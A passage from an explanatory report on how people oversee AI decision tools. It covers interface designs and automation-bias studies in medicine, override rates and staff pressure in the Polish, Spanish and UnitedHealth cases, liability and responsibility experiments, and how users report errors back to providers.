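The tasks differed in what people could do when they disagreed with the AI. In the meal experiment, participants could look at the photograph again and see the rice that the AI had missed. In the diagnostic trial, one physician noticed that the AI had described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F as having a fever, and corrected it. The heart-sound AI gave a one-word answer, so participants who disagreed could only replay the recording and reconsider whether they had heard a murmur.

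The stated accuracy of an AI tool also affects when a user should defer to it. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly on her own and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, she is wrong and the AI is right in 24% of all cases (25% × 96%), while she is right and the AI is wrong in 3% (75% × 4%). When they disagree, the odds are therefore 8 to 1 in favour of the AI, and she should change her answer. If the AI is really right only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives odds of 2 to 1 in her favour. Her mistake is then believing the 96% figure, since giving way would be reasonable if that figure were correct. Everett and colleagues, by contrast, reminded their physicians that the AI could be wrong and encouraged them to challenge it.

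She could in principle discover the decline by counting disagreements. Under the same assumptions, she should expect to disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about 3 in every 10 recordings, rising to 4 or 5 at 60% accuracy and 7 or 8 at 0%. A rise from 3 to 4 or 5 is easy to miss. Even if the count rises to 8, she can't tell who is at fault unless she learns some of the right answers, and participants in the heart-sound procedure got no feedback on whether they had been right. Because they judged first, they had evidence of a malfunction but no way to interpret it, which may be why they lost confidence in themselves.

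This account fits the results, but nobody has tested it. One could repeat the heart-sound experiment with a stated accuracy of either 96% or 75%, and show the correct answers to half the participants in each condition. If judging first helps only those who see the answers, the lack of feedback explains the original result. If it also helps those told 75%, the stated accuracy explains much of that result.

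### Advice on request

A tool can show advice only when the user asks for it. In the meal experiment, this worked about as well as the other forcing steps, and it adds no work in easy cases. But a user who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tried this arrangement in 2024 with AI Consult, a language model that reviewed a visit when the clinician clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda's notes also described many cases in which clinicians asked for feedback, received correct advice and did not act on it. The company rebuilt the tool to run in the background.

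### AI as critic or safety net

A safety net lets the user work alone and alerts her only if the software finds a problem with what she has done. She forms her own judgment first without an extra step, and has far fewer outputs to deal with.

The rebuilt AI Consult checks the record whenever a clinician finishes a section. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell means there is advice she can ignore, and a red pop-up means she must read the advice before going on, though she still makes the decision. Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered checking the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also showed red alerts too often over missing details of the patient's history, and in one version, dismissing a red alert could trigger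 another.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without the tool. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The researchers work for Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool uses. The reviewers judged written notes, and a tool that prompts for missing details can improve those notes without changing much for the patient.

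A later randomised trial at the same clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients and measured their outcomes. Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were better in the AI group, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in that group and 2.0% in the other, with no significant difference after adjustment. The range of uncertainty still includes a worthwhile benefit.

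Ignored alerts may be part of the reason. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases. So users can under-rely on a safety net even when they must read every serious alert.

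*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a better example of a sparing alert, the "safety net" in the German breast screening programme. Radiologists saw an alert in 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group, or about 1 in 117. They accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every eleven alerts shown. The same software labelled 59% of the examinations as normal. Radiologists still referred 8,032 of those for further discussion, and 20 of the women turned out to have cancers that would have been missed if the radiologists had treated the "normal" label as final.

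### One recommendation or several options

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found no sign that a menu of options left users freer to think than a single recommendation did, though it seems reasonable to expect that it would. In their study, 228 American critical care physicians chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with complicated sepsis. Some saw one recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and some saw options to avoid. A panel of five experts had rated every possible choice in advance.

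| | Physicians chose a best-rated treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47% | – |
| One recommendation | 56% | 32% |
| Options to consider | 48% | 31% |
| Options to avoid | 43% | 43% |

Physicians shown one recommendation did significantly better than those shown options to avoid, although neither group differed significantly from physicians without AI. The AI's recommendations for these cases were poor, and physicians sometimes adopted them. More often they chose a slightly different treatment, such as a little more fluid or a lower dose, and they did so much more often when the recommendation was bad. A few wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. Physicians shown several options complained of contradictory advice, and 23 of those shown options to avoid said they would rather be shown what to do.

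A single recommendation worked here as a suggestion that users could challenge. That depends on users knowing enough to challenge it and on the decision allowing small adjustments. A bank officer who must either approve or refuse cannot make such adjustments.

### Confidence signals

A tool can display its overall accuracy or the probability that it is right about the current case. Users can't tell from overall accuracy which outputs to doubt, and in the heart-sound experiment, seeing it may have led people to keep trusting the tool when that trust was no longer justified. A probability for the current case is more useful if it is lower when the tool is wrong. In the meal experiment, a message showing the AI's confidence whenever it was low did no better than an explanation alone.

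*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial posted in June 2026, had more success with a combination of the two. The researchers who had planted errors in ChatGPT-4o's advice now tested 72 AI-trained physicians with ChatGPT-5.1, again inserting serious errors into three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw a nudge, a prompt that steers attention without forcing a choice. It showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, then gave each recommendation an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating averaged scores from three language models of different families.

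Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points on each. The trial can't separate the effect of the general figure from that of the lights. The errors may also have been easier for the lights to flag than those in real use, because the researchers wrote them. A mistake that ChatGPT makes unprompted is more likely to be one that other models share, and if all four models gave the same wrong answer, the light beside it would turn green.

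### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to let users judge each piece of advice on its merits, and the FDA's test for decision support depends on this, but the results are mixed. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians whether patients were struggling to breathe because of pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Unaided, they were right 73% of the time. They then saw predictions from a normal AI model for three patients and from a deliberately biased one for another three. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the chest X-ray had influenced the prediction.

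| Change in accuracy from 73% | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps did not significantly change the damage done by the biased model. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes some that plainly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that about two-thirds of participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased against or towards certain groups of patients. Many may therefore not have been looking for bias.

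Language models write explanations that are easier to read, but these can mislead people more when the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports the skin-disease study in which people with more clinical training were less swayed by wrong answers. In one part, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, with AI predictions that were right for ten images and wrong for two. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points with the prediction alone and 13.4 points with a written explanation. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 and 21.1 points. The explanations seldom invented features, but they described real, ambiguous ones, such as one half of a mole not matching the other, in the language of melanoma.

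The second part involved 153 primary care physicians and a wider range of skin diseases. Wrong predictions barely lowered their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. This is only limited evidence that the physicians resisted wrong advice, because they got just 11.5% of first diagnoses right unaided and so had few correct answers to lose. Predictions with written explanations helped them no more than predictions alone.

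Final accuracy was the same whether participants or the AI answered first, but seeing the AI's answer first increased the share of people who were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians given written explanations, that share rose by 19 percentage points, the largest increase for any explanation they saw.

Other kinds of explanation have helped specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations modelled on their own way of reasoning, although 20 got worse. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared three styles of advice with no advice among 101 radiologists. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning helped most, while a list of possible diagnoses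 made radiologists more likely to follow the model when it was wrong. Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists. Heat maps helped neurosurgeons less. In an experiment covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

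### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

One idea that makes sense of much of this is that explanations help when they make it cheaper to check the advice. A busy person checks an output if the expected benefit is greater than the effort:

chance that the advice is wrong × loss that a check would prevent > cost of the check

Suppose 5% of a benefits tool's flags are wrong, and each wrong flag takes a caseworker an hour to correct. A check that always catches the error saves her an average of three minutes per flag, minus the time the check takes. If the explanation gives the declared income and the income in the tax record, with links to both, she can compare them in half a minute, so checking saves her time. If it refers to "an earnings pattern unlike similar claimants", she might need half an hour to investigate, and will probably accept the flag. The claimant would still want her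 to check, because her calculation leaves out what he loses when a flag is wrong.

Checking a heat map takes a lot of work. A doctor has to work out which structure it highlights, decide whether that structure could matter, and then guess how far the prediction depended on it. A line of reasoning about a scan is easier to check because she can compare each step with the scan. A dermatologist can quickly test a remark about a mole's border against what she knows, but someone without medical training can't, so the remark becomes just another reason to believe the AI.

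The meal experiment shows that making advice easy to check isn't enough. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so people could find the one it had missed by glancing at the photograph. Those who saw the advice at once still followed it 64% of the time when it was wrong. People did better when something made them stop first. A good explanation makes checking easier, and a forcing step gives people a reason to check, so a design may need both. The experiments above did not measure how much effort each check took, so this remains a plausible interpretation of their results.

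### Matching the design to the work

The table lists each design with the conditions in which researchers have tried it. Most of the evidence is medical, so a bank or benefits office that adopts one of these designs should test it on its own cases.

| Design | Where it has worked | Where it has failed or made no clear difference | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | Written diagnostic cases with an accurate language model | Skin diagnosis, where more people were right only when the AI was | Users anchor on the advice |
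| Own judgement first | Meal photographs, where users could see the AI's mistake | Heart sounds, with a failing AI, a stated accuracy of 96% and no feedback | Time, and a language model may copy the user's answer |
| Advice on request | Meal photographs, about as well as other forcing steps | Kenyan clinics, where clinicians didn't use it in about 40% of visits | People who are confidently wrong don't ask |
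| Safety net | Breast screening with rare alerts; clinical notes in Kenya | Treatment failures in Kenya, where clinicians often followed red alerts only in part | Alert fatigue, and users may take silence as approval |
| One recommendation | Complex sepsis, compared with options to avoid | Complex sepsis, compared with no AI | Some users adopt bad advice |
| Several options, or options to avoid | No clear success in the sepsis experiment | Complex sepsis, where physicians found them confusing or unhelpful | Extra effort to interpret |
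| Confidence signals | Planted errors, with ratings from three other models | Meal photographs; a general accuracy figure during a malfunction | False reassurance when the signal is wrong |
| Explanations | Dermatologists and radiologists who could check the reasoning against the image | Heat maps from a biased model; fluent explanations of wrong answers for the public | Reading time, and wrong advice becomes more persuasive |

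## Giving users the time, authority and protection to disagree

Prompting a caseworker to think before accepting a score does little good if she has 15 seconds per question and must defend every disagreement in writing. An organisation can turn a tool's suggestions into decisions, without changing the software, by making disagreement slower or riskier than agreement.

The most direct way to discourage disagreement is to set a target for how closely staff should follow the tool. A quota of finished cases can have the same effect. Suppose a caseworker must complete 60 interviews in seven hours, or one every seven minutes. Accepting a score takes no extra time, but changing one requires a ten-minute written justification. If she disagrees with six scores a day, the paperwork takes an hour and she ends the day about nine interviews short. She can meet the quota only by disagreeing less often.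 Written reasons can help the provider find faults, but requiring them only from staff who disagree gives staff a reason to accept scores they think are wrong.

Pre-filled forms also make it easier to agree with the tool. Accepting its answer takes one click, while changing it may mean searching a list of codes. Similar extra work put people off correcting wrong suggestions in the labelling experiment. The threat of discipline can also discourage overrides, even if managers rarely act on it. If staff know that someone may question an override months later but nobody questions an acceptance, accepting is safer for them whenever they are unsure.

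Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) use the term "decision substitution" for what happens when a provider sells a tool as decision support, but clinicians under pressure to see more patients adopt its recommendations with little or no assessment of their own. They argue that this happens but don't measure it, though some figures are available from individual organisations.

### Fifteen seconds a question in Poland

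From 2014, software in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About a third were put in the profile for people with the least "employment potential", and in practice most of them could get no help. The government intended the tool to be advisory, and counsellors could change a profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, or about 1 in 170. Almost half of the counsellors had changed at least one, so ignorance of the option doesn't explain the low rate.

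Counsellors who changed a profile had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, while those who accepted it did not. A message also reminded them that the system recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider the result in detail, but also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned their decision.

Counsellors had very little time for each interview. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and in December of that year the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. The software filled in the answers to 8 of its 24 questions from existing records, so the counsellor had about 20 seconds for each of the other 16. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which allowed at most 15 seconds a question.

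Counsellors had more influence than the override rate suggests, because they decided how to ask the questions and which of the fixed answers to tick. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people if she thought the only problem was the lack of an address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. None of this counted as an override unless the counsellor changed the final profile. Unemployed people couldn't correct the answers, because the ministry advised counsellors to keep the list hidden, and they couldn't appeal against the profile. Extra paperwork for overrides may therefore have led staff to use some of their judgement when choosing the answers, where nobody could review it.

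Few people involved seem to have thought the profiles were accurate enough to make an override rate of 0.58% harmless. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against it on procedural grounds, because the government had decided which data to use, a decision parliament should have made by law. The government withdrew the system in 2019, so no court decided whether counsellors had a real chance to disagree.

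Extra steps don't always discourage staff from overriding a tool. Allegheny County's child-protection screeners often overrode the highest scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval. But they could open the original records, while a Polish counsellor had only a few minutes and a questionnaire. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a later study of the Polish system, concludes that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all affected whether staff could oversee it. Removing the justification box alone might therefore have changed little.

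### Spanish police and prisons

VioGén, a tool used by Spanish police, scores the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. The score determines her protection, from occasional discreet checks at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest. Officers can raise the score, but the New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that they accept it about 95% of the time, according to officials. It also reports that a judicial review looked at 98 women who were killed after VioGén assessed them, and 55 had scores of negligible or low risk.

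The 95% figure appears in several places but may come from a single measurement. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces it to a 2014 study. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, repeats it and concludes that police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. The figure doesn't establish that, since officers might agree with 95% of the scores after careful thought. The 55 deaths don't settle the question either, because if most women who report violence receive low scores, many of the deaths will be among them even if the tool ranks risk fairly well. A better test would be to review those 55 files to see whether the officer had evidence of greater danger, and enough time and authority to act on it.

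Spain's government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025 (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). The 95% figure predates the overhaul, so it doesn't measure how officers use the new version.

Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk of reoffending. Catalan law requires a risk assessment before a prisoner's final release, and staff can change the tool's result. But *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites reports of several cases in which staff lowered a high score and gave their reasons, only for prosecutors to use the original score to oppose release. The staff's authority to override the score lost much of its value once the file left the prison. An override and the reason for it need to stay attached to the score wherever it is sent.

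### An American insurer and the 1% target

The dispute over nH Predict involves a direct form of pressure on staff, a target for agreeing with the tool. The tool belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. It estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need by comparing her with about six million others. Patients and their families sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the tool to deny care. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. The insurer stopped paying after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

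Much of what people repeat about the case is still an allegation.

| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Managers wanted rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed this target in 2023 risked discipline | The news outlet STAT, from internal documents | Reported, but no court has ruled on it |
| Denials of care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict | A US Senate staff report, as the court describes it | An investigation's finding, which doesn't show that the tool caused the rise |
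| The tool has a 90% error rate | The patients' complaint | Alleged |
| The tool made coverage decisions in place of physicians | The patients' complaint | UnitedHealth denies it, and the court hasn't decided |

If the target was reported accurately, staff had almost no room for judgement, since 1% of a 20-day stay is about five hours. If the target applied to the average stay, a coordinator who kept one patient for two extra days would have had to make up those days by shortening other patients' stays.

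The 90% figure needs more caution because, as Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, it is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and by the complaint's account only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, of 10,000 patients refused care, 20 would appeal and 18 would win. Those 20 appeals are weak evidence about the other 9,980 denials, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also describes a separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna, which alleges that its doctors denied claims in batches at about one a second.

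The surviving claims against UnitedHealth rest on its own policy documents, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents going back to November 2017 about the performance reviews, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend care (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The court also ordered it to produce documents about its internal AI review board, but not the tool's source code or data. The court considered the management of the staff more relevant than the code to the question of who actually made the decisions.

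By late September 2026, no court had ruled on whether the tool replaced physicians' decisions. In August, the two sides were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026), and the expert reports and the request to proceed as a class action were still to come.

### Blame for following and blame for overriding

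A doctor who follows wrong advice from the software can be blamed because she signed the order that harmed the patient. She can also be blamed for overriding correct advice, since the hospital has a record that the software warned her. Experiments with mock jurors, members of the public who judge an invented lawsuit, suggest that this second risk is real.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a story about a physician who accepted or rejected AI advice on a drug dose. The patient was harmed in every version. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged a physician who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual dose, a physician who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no comparable protection.

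In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, a 2025 experiment by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI tool had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. These percentages don't predict verdicts, because real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and many claims never reach a jury.

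A careful doctor might follow an alert she doubts for fear of being sued. Nobody sues her over the many false alerts she correctly dismisses, but one wrong dismissal could be the main evidence against her. Patients may then undergo tests they don't need.

In *Between the Algorithm’s Recommendation and the Individual’s Will*, Łaszewska-Hellrigel (2026) describes this pressure through an invented case. A patient with failing lungs calmly refuses a ventilator, as is his right, while the hospital's software repeatedly prompts staff not to delay. The doctor who respects his refusal feels she must justify both her own judgement and her departure from the software's advice. Łaszewska-Hellrigel proposes "protected deviation", which would let staff depart from an output for good reason without coming under suspicion. Some clinicians would welcome such backing. Mingels (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews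 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, and the clinicians reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors or uncertainty in AI tools.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person nominally in charge of a system who takes the blame when it fails. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control-room indicator showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators who misread the situation.

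*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the related argument that people are generally unable to correct algorithms as governments expect them to, so a rule requiring human oversight can make a faulty tool seem acceptable while agencies and providers escape responsibility for it. A Polish counsellor with 15 seconds per question fits this description well, but a radiologist who has the scan in front of her, enough time and full authority to disagree does not, because she has real control over the result. Elish's argument is about people who are blamed for more than they could control, so it doesn't excuse everyone who works with software.

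There is also a good case for making one person clearly responsible. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports an experiment in which students on a simulated flying task made fewer automation-bias errors when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance. In an earlier study by Mosier and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no difference, but those who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. What people are accountable for seems to matter a great deal. A nurse who must explain her accuracy has a reason to check the tool, but having to explain any departure from it would give her a reason not to.

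### A trial of shared and sole responsibility

Liu and Wu directly tested the effect of responsibility in a randomised experiment, published in July 2026 as *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They recruited 105 licensed physicians through a Chinese online platform and analysed results from the 96 who passed attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, rated their confidence, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could change their answer if the advice differed from it.

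Before starting, three of the groups read a statement about who was accountable for the diagnosis, while the control group read none. One statement made physicians fully responsible, and another divided responsibility equally between them and the AI's developers. Physicians in the third, "dynamic" group saw reminders of their accountability when they disagreed with the AI.

| Group (24 physicians each) | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
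|---|---|---|
| Control | 59% | 15 points |
| Full responsibility | 60% | 19 points |
| Equal responsibility | 50% | 38 points |
| Dynamic responsibility | 72% | 4 points |

The dynamic group beat the control group by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Giving physicians full responsibility made no detectable difference, perhaps because they already assume they have it. Physicians told that they shared responsibility were much more overconfident or underconfident than the control group. Their accuracy was also about 10 points lower, though this could be due to chance. They did significantly worse than the fully responsible group, which gives some support for clear personal responsibility.

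The trial doesn't show that changing the law on liability would improve diagnosis, since no participant could be sued or disciplined. It also doesn't show why the reminders worked. A message at the moment of disagreement might help by making physicians stop and reread the case, even if it never mentioned responsibility. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible participants felt, and they acknowledge that staff might start to ignore the reminders over time. They also give no accuracy figure for the AI alone, so it is unclear how much of the dynamic group's gain came from accepting good advice and how much from rejecting bad advice.

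Two details are reasons to replicate the study before any hospital copies its design. Simple randomisation followed by exclusions would rarely leave exactly 24 people in every group, and the article doesn't explain how this happened. The 4-point gap is also surprisingly small. Over ten cases, a physician who is 70% sure of every answer and right 70% of the time in the long run would still be off by about 11 points on average, just by chance.

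### What a manager should be able to show

A manager should be able to show that reviewers have the authority and competence the legal tests cover, and that they can disagree with the tool without missing their quotas, losing pay or harming their reputations. Nobody has tested the conditions below as a set, and meeting them doesn't prove that reviewers catch errors, but a missing condition is a specific reason to doubt that they can.

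| What the manager should be able to show | Case or result behind it |
|---|---|
| Quotas that leave enough time for difficult cases, based on timing real ones | Polish counsellors had 15 to 20 seconds a question |
| Similar effort for accepting and overriding, with time for paperwork included in the workload | Poland required a written justification only for changes, and counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles |
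| Access to the original records, so that a user can check a doubtful score | Allegheny's screeners often departed from wrong scores |
| Overrides that stay attached to the score when the file moves on | Prosecutors in Catalonia reportedly cited scores that prison staff had lowered |
| Appraisals, bonuses and disciplinary rules with no target for agreeing with the tool | The alleged 1% target at naviHealth |
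| A written promise that reviews after a bad outcome will consider what the user knew at the time, whether she followed the tool or overrode it | Mock jurors judged the same missed bleed more harshly when the AI had detected it |
| One named person who answers for the accuracy of each decision and has the conditions above | Students accountable for accuracy made fewer errors, and physicians told that they shared responsibility did worse than those with sole responsibility |

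## Reporting errors and outcomes back to the system

When a caseworker overrides a wrong flag, she protects one claimant, but the tool will flag the next person for the same reason unless someone who can change the software learns what went wrong. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, reviewed published frameworks for managing AI in health care. Several of the frameworks recommend a system for reporting errors, failures and misses. The paper also notes that most American hospitals use predictive models, but only half check them for bias and two-thirds for accuracy. A hospital that does neither depends on its staff to notice problems.

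### What users can contribute

Users can send back several kinds of information, each needed by different people. The examples and time limits in this table are suggestions, since the law sets deadlines only for some serious incidents.

| Contribution | Example | Who needs it | How soon | What makes it usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | A doctor removes an invented dose from a drafted letter | The provider, through the deployer | Saved at once, reviewed in batches | The draft beside the final text, with factual errors marked |
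| Override with its reason | A loan officer approves an applicant with a low score | The deployer, and anyone who later relies on the score | When she decides | The fact that changed her mind, and whether the tool had it |
| Outcome learned later | A patient who triggered no alert turns out to have had sepsis | Whoever measures the tool's accuracy | When known, even months later | A link to the original output, the treatment given, and how doctors established the outcome |
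| Recurring fault | An alert keeps appearing on the wrong ward | The person who manages the tool for the deployer, then the provider | Within days | Several case numbers and what the cases have in common |
| Incident report | A patient gets ten times the right dose after wrong advice | The deployer's safety team, then the provider and sometimes a regulator | The same day | What happened and who was harmed, without waiting to prove the cause |

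Software can easily store every correction users make, but the reason for a correction is often unclear. A doctor who edits a drafted letter may be removing a dangerous mistake or changing "commence" to "start", and most stored edits will be changes of style. If the doctor could tick a box marked "factual error", the provider could find the mistakes without reading hundreds of harmless edits.

The reason recorded for an override should show whether the user thought the output was wrong, but menus of reasons often leave this out. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared. In 650 of those overrides, they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". These are sensible next steps, but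 they don't show whether the alert was right. A clinician could choose the first reason both for a patient with dangerously high blood pressure and for one whose reading was high only because they had just been running. It would be more useful to ask clinicians first whether the recommendation was wrong, or was reasonable in general but unsuitable for this patient.

Outcomes are the best evidence of whether a tool was right. A deployer can collect many of them automatically, but it needs users to report the ones its records miss, for example when a patient goes to another hospital and their daughter phones to say what happened. Users also need a way to report problems the tool failed to flag. If a patient deteriorates and no alert appears, the nurse can't use a feedback button attached to alerts, so the patient's record needs a button too.

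### A useless report and a useful one

Consider again the benefits tool that confuses claimants with other people of the same name. A caseworker who has just met her third case this month might write: "Earnings flag wrong AGAIN. Please fix!!" Whoever receives this can't tell which claims she means, what was wrong with the flags or whether anyone suffered. They will have to phone her, and by then she may have forgotten the details. This is a report of the same fault that the provider could act on:

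| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Case | Three claim numbers, flagged on 3, 11 and 19 November |
| Tool version | 4.2, installed on 1 November |
| Inputs | Name, address and date of birth on each claim, and the payroll record that the tool matched to it |
| Output | "Undeclared earnings, high priority" on all three |
| Action taken | Overrode all three flags |
| Evidence | The dates of birth on the claim and the payroll record differ each time |
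| Consequence | The agency stopped one payment for nine days, and the claimant missed her rent |

An engineer could rerun the three claims and quickly find that the matching rule ignores dates of birth. The version number helps the engineer decide whether to look first at the latest update. The report must include the inputs the tool used at the time, because if a colleague has since corrected the record, the engineer may rerun the claim, get no flag and conclude that nothing is wrong. Knowing what the error led to helps the provider decide whether to fix the fault this week or in the next planned release.

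The provider can also use the evidence to dispute the report. For example, one of the three claimants may in fact have had a second job and given her employer the wrong date of birth. The caseworker doesn't have to explain the cause, but if she has a theory she should label it as one, so that nobody mistakes it for a fact and spends a week testing it. Claim numbers are better than names because the provider rarely needs to know who the claimants are, and data-protection law limits what the agency may pass on.

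The software already has the case number, version, inputs, output and recorded action, so a well-designed report form would fill these in and leave the user to add only the evidence and the consequence. That might cut the time needed from ten minutes to two.

Real faults can be just as visible to users. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that asked nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's long-term problem list instead of the reason for the current admission. Another alert, meant for doctors admitting patients to hospital, also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. A nurse might not know how either rule worked, but if she wrote "this keeps appearing for people who are here for a hip operation and had depression years ago", she would give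 the programmer almost all the information needed.

### How often users report, and how well

Users often give no feedback when they override a tool, and much of what they give is unusable. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which records who agreed to the override but not why. They typed a comment for only 13,461, and 68% of those comments were meaningless strings such as "CCCC". Only about one override in a thousand had a readable comment, and some of those comments said only that a doctor had allowed it.

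The blood-pressure alert drew comments much more often, with 98 from 1,243 appearances, or about 8 per 100. Clinicians wrote that another doctor was responsible for the problem, that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, that they disagreed with the advice or that the alert disrupted their work. Sending the alert to someone else might fix the first problem, and checking the patient's record for past side effects might fix the second. A single alert in one study differs greatly from millions of alerts across two hospitals, so the comparison can't show why people wrote more. One plausible reason is that people comment more when they have fewer alerts to deal with.

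Even a small number of comments can show that an alert is broken. In *Cranky comments* (2019), published in the medical informatics journal JAMIA, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues examined 120 alerts that had each attracted at least ten override comments. They read samples of the comments and judged that 62 of the alerts were broken and 13 more could be improved. They then tested ways of finding the broken alerts automatically. Ranking alerts by number of comments did worse than chance, with 8 broken alerts in the top 20. Ranking them by words that suggested irritation put 16 in the top 20, and a simple statistical classifier put 17 there.

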